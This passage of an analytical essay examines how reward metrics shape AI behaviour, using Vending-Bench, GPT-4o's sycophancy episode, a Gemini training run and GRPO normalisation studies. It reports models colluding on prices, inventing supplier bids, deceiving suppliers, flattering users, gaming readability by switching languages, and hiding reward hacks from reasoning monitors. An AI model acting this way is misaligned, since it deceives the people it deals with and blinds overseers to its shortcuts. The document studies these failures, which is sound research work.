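In a variant called the arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, organised a price cartel there, raised the price of bottled water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. It also told a supplier that other distributors were offering chips for $0.50 to $0.80. Andon Labs says the model made up these quotes, according to Inc.

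Later models varied in whether they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found from Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning that it declined to collude because it considered collusion risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

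Claude Opus 5 set a record for the solo test in the summer of 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it also made up supplier bids, and that over six arena runs it broke 11 truces and paid customers $8.54 in refunds. A refund lowers the balance immediately and raises it later only if it protects future sales. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict refunds this low for something that people value but the score omits.

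In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covered three newer models. None colluded, but all three deceived suppliers:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
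| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers in different ways but finished the arena with balances within $200 of each other. Someone who saw only the balances would not know that either model had deceived suppliers.

### What a low or high balance can mean

A low balance doesn't establish that a model behaved well. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the solo test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model kept asking whether it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Some of its suspicion was justified,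 since the benchmark does include suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt.

Awareness of the test also makes the bad behaviour harder to interpret. Other AI models play the suppliers, and Andon Labs notes that a model can rationalise unethical actions if it thinks they affect no real people. A model that lies to a simulated supplier might treat a real one better. The results also don't separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the prompt's wording. Running the same models with an added sentence that forbids deception, and then with a target such as $8,000 instead of the maximum, would help separate them.

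In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test that uses real money, models invent their own businesses and compete on profit. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

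The ranking rewarded inactivity because the period was so short. Andon Labs lists one business with no sales and a loss of $18, and another with four sales and a loss of $177. The second may have had better prospects, but after 77 hours it ranked lower on profit. Early investment also looks like failure in Freeciv, which made mid-game scores misleading. A metric for sales or repeat customers would distinguish a business that started cautiously from one that never started, though a model could raise sales by selling at a loss.

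### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and found that it had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

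In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that removed only the new signal, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

For example, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The frank answer wins on the primary signal alone, but if the two signals are added with equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2. It wins whenever the weight on user ratings is more than 0.6 times the weight on the primary signal. Adding user ratings then makes the model worse, even though they measure something the designers care about.

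Exact targets would not have this problem, because a gain on the new metric couldn't pay for a loss on an old one.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model trained to earn approval would be expected to do well on such ratings, so the trial was a poor substitute for a held-out metric. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

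OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to let behavioural problems block a release. A blocking test works more like a constraint than an added reward signal, because a model that fails it can't compensate with more thumbs-up ratings.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to fool a test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

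Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

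The last figure is a share of the hacks, not of all the tasks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and the 26% rise in telltale features meant 26% more hacks. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than the 61% fall in telltale words, so the model may also have used fewer of those words when discussing a hack. The word count alone would have made the run look like a success.

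Google hid the reasoning from the scoring in a comparison run, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the fall in mentions. The quoted comparison doesn't include how often the model hacked in the second run, so the 26% rise may have had another cause.

A model can avoid a penalty on talk of shortcuts by not taking them or by not mentioning them, and if it only stops mentioning them, it still gets the reward for taking them. The reasoning had also been a held-out measurement that developers could use to find hacks the score had missed, and the penalty spoiled it by making the reasoning affect the reward. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

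### How one reward drowns another

Even a well-chosen signal may have little effect if its values hardly vary. GRPO compares answers within a group by subtracting the group's mean reward, so a reward that gives every answer 0.9 cancels out. A reward's influence therefore depends on its spread, which designers can easily overlook when they set weights.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the effect. Suppose the procedure adds K uncorrelated rewards and then calculates the advantage of the total. For a large group of answers, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

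σᵢ / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i. A correlation of 1 means that the reward fully determines which answers training encourages, and 0 means that it has no linear influence.

Their example has two rewards with the same average and standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so its correlation is 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. A designer who gave the two equal weights would train the model almost entirely on the second.

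The formula also shows how much added rewards dilute the original one. A single reward has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding one uncorrelated reward of equal spread reduces that correlation to 0.71, and adding three reduces it to 0.50. OpenAI's primary signal may have lost influence in this way, but the company hasn't published the spreads or weights of its signals.

Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately, by subtracting its group mean and dividing by its group standard deviation, before adding the rewards together. The two rewards in the example then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the total, whatever their original scales.

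### Translations in the wrong language

The researchers tested this on translation with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. A small Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO to translate into Japanese learned to answer in simple English instead, which scored well for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. The model's average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

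The same thing happened in translation from English to Chinese. The researchers also tried to fix it directly by heavily penalising output that a language detector didn't recognise as Chinese. As a measure that wasn't part of the reward, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each translation with one from the untrained model.

| | Output not in Chinese | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
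| Untrained model | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Separate normalisation | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| Separate normalisation with language penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The penalty is good evidence for the idea behind the 2022 proposal. It added one requirement, that the output be in Chinese, and quality improved greatly on a measure not used in training. Separate normalisation achieved nearly the same result with no new requirement, so the original two rewards were adequate once both had some influence. Unlike the penalty, normalisation did not require the researchers to know what had gone wrong, which is an advantage when nobody has yet noticed the unintended strategy.

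Separate normalisation also has drawbacks. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a general quality score with a reward for keeping to a reference length, the two rewards conflicted and the trained models barely changed. For one model, quality fell from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score rose from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider it right for a model to stay near its starting point when rewards conflict, but a developer might disagree because the training achieved so little.

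Normalisation also gives all rewards equal importance unless the designer adds weights, and it can magnify rare events. If one answer in a group of 16 fails a yes-or-no check, its normalised score on that check is −3.75. If half the group fails, each failure scores only −0.97. A large penalty for a rare failure is useful when the check is reliable but harmful when the check misjudges one answer in 16.

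### When different results look the same

Adding rewards before normalising also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages of the worse and better answers.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
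| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

When GRPO compares two answers and one meets neither requirement, the other is reinforced equally whether it meets one requirement or both. GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, preserves that difference by normalising each reward separately before adding them. It then rescales the sum across the whole batch so that the adjustments don't grow as designers add rewards.

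One experiment compared two training methods, GDPO and GRPO, on small models learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, while the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and correct formatting fell to 0%. The wider range of the correctness reward (−3 to 3, compared with 0 to 1 for format) can't fully explain this failure, because ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards on the same scales and learned the format most of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

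### Easy rewards and hard ones

Normalising two rewards to the same scale doesn't make them equally easy to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Both GRPO and GDPO maximised the length reward within about 100 training steps, and correctness fell at first. It then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO. The smallest model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

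Changing the weights was an unreliable way to restore the balance. With a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Designers therefore can't assume that halving a reward's weight will halve its emphasis.

A more effective change was to give the length reward only when the answer was also correct, so that a short wrong answer no longer received any reward. With GDPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. The change removed an unintended strategy by combining the two existing metrics differently, without adding a new one.

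### From two rewards to three

Liu and colleagues' programming experiment comes close to the comparison that the CARMI researchers left for later, although its rewards are quantities to maximise and not targets. They trained a model with two rewards, for passing tests and for short, correct answers. They then trained it with a third reward for code that ran without crashing or failing to compile. They measured faulty code in both cases, so it served as a held-out metric in the first. These are the results with GDPO on four sets of problems:

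| Problem set | Tests passed, untrained | Two rewards | Three rewards | Faulty code, untrained | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 28.1% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 32.9% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 47.3% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 29.7% | 13.2% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 46.5% | 71.2% | 69.4% | 27.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 28.1% | 48.4% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

Faulty code became less common even before it affected the reward, because a program that crashes usually fails its tests. An unmeasured quality can therefore improve when it helps with a measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same favourable case in teaching.

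Rewarding the quality directly reduced faults further on all four sets. The share of tests passed fell on each set, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO, the third reward also reduced faults on all four sets, but the pass rate rose on three and fell on one, so the small changes in pass rate may be due to chance.

The third reward, for bug-free code, had an obvious loophole because a program that does nothing also runs without errors and would earn it in full. The pass rates suggest that such programs did not become common, presumably because they earned nothing from the other two rewards. Once the reward accounted for faulty code, the experiment had no held-out metric left, such as the programs' readability or speed, so it can't establish whether the third reward improved anything beyond what it measured.

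### Rubrics as sums with many terms

A rubric is one way to apply the advice to use more metrics, because a designer can list dozens of criteria in plain language. If training adds up the item scores, the rubric is another summed reward, and overlapping items can outweigh the others.

Suppose a rubric has six yes-or-no items. Five are differently worded versions of a requirement for detail, so an answer meets all of them or none. The sixth requires the answer to be accurate. If half the answers meet each item and accuracy is unrelated to detail, the standard deviation is 2.5 for the five detail items together and 0.5 for the accuracy item. The ratio is again five to one, so accuracy has a correlation of only 0.20 with the advantage.

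Normalising each item separately doesn't help here. It gives every item the same spread, but the five detail items still rise and fall together, and the correlation for accuracy remains 0.20. Combining the five into one item before normalising would raise that correlation to 0.71. This may partly explain why grouping checklist items recovered some of the lost quality in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, although that method also required an answer to meet every item in a group.

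In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues got better answers by removing a random part of the checklist at each training step. In the six-item example, keeping three random items at each step would leave out accuracy half the time. Otherwise, its correlation would rise to 0.45, because only two detail items would be scored with it. The average over all steps would be 0.22, almost the same as with the full rubric. If real rubrics behave like this, the improvement didn't come from giving neglected criteria more influence. Changing the items at each step may instead have made it harder for the model to learn a trick that exploited particular ones.
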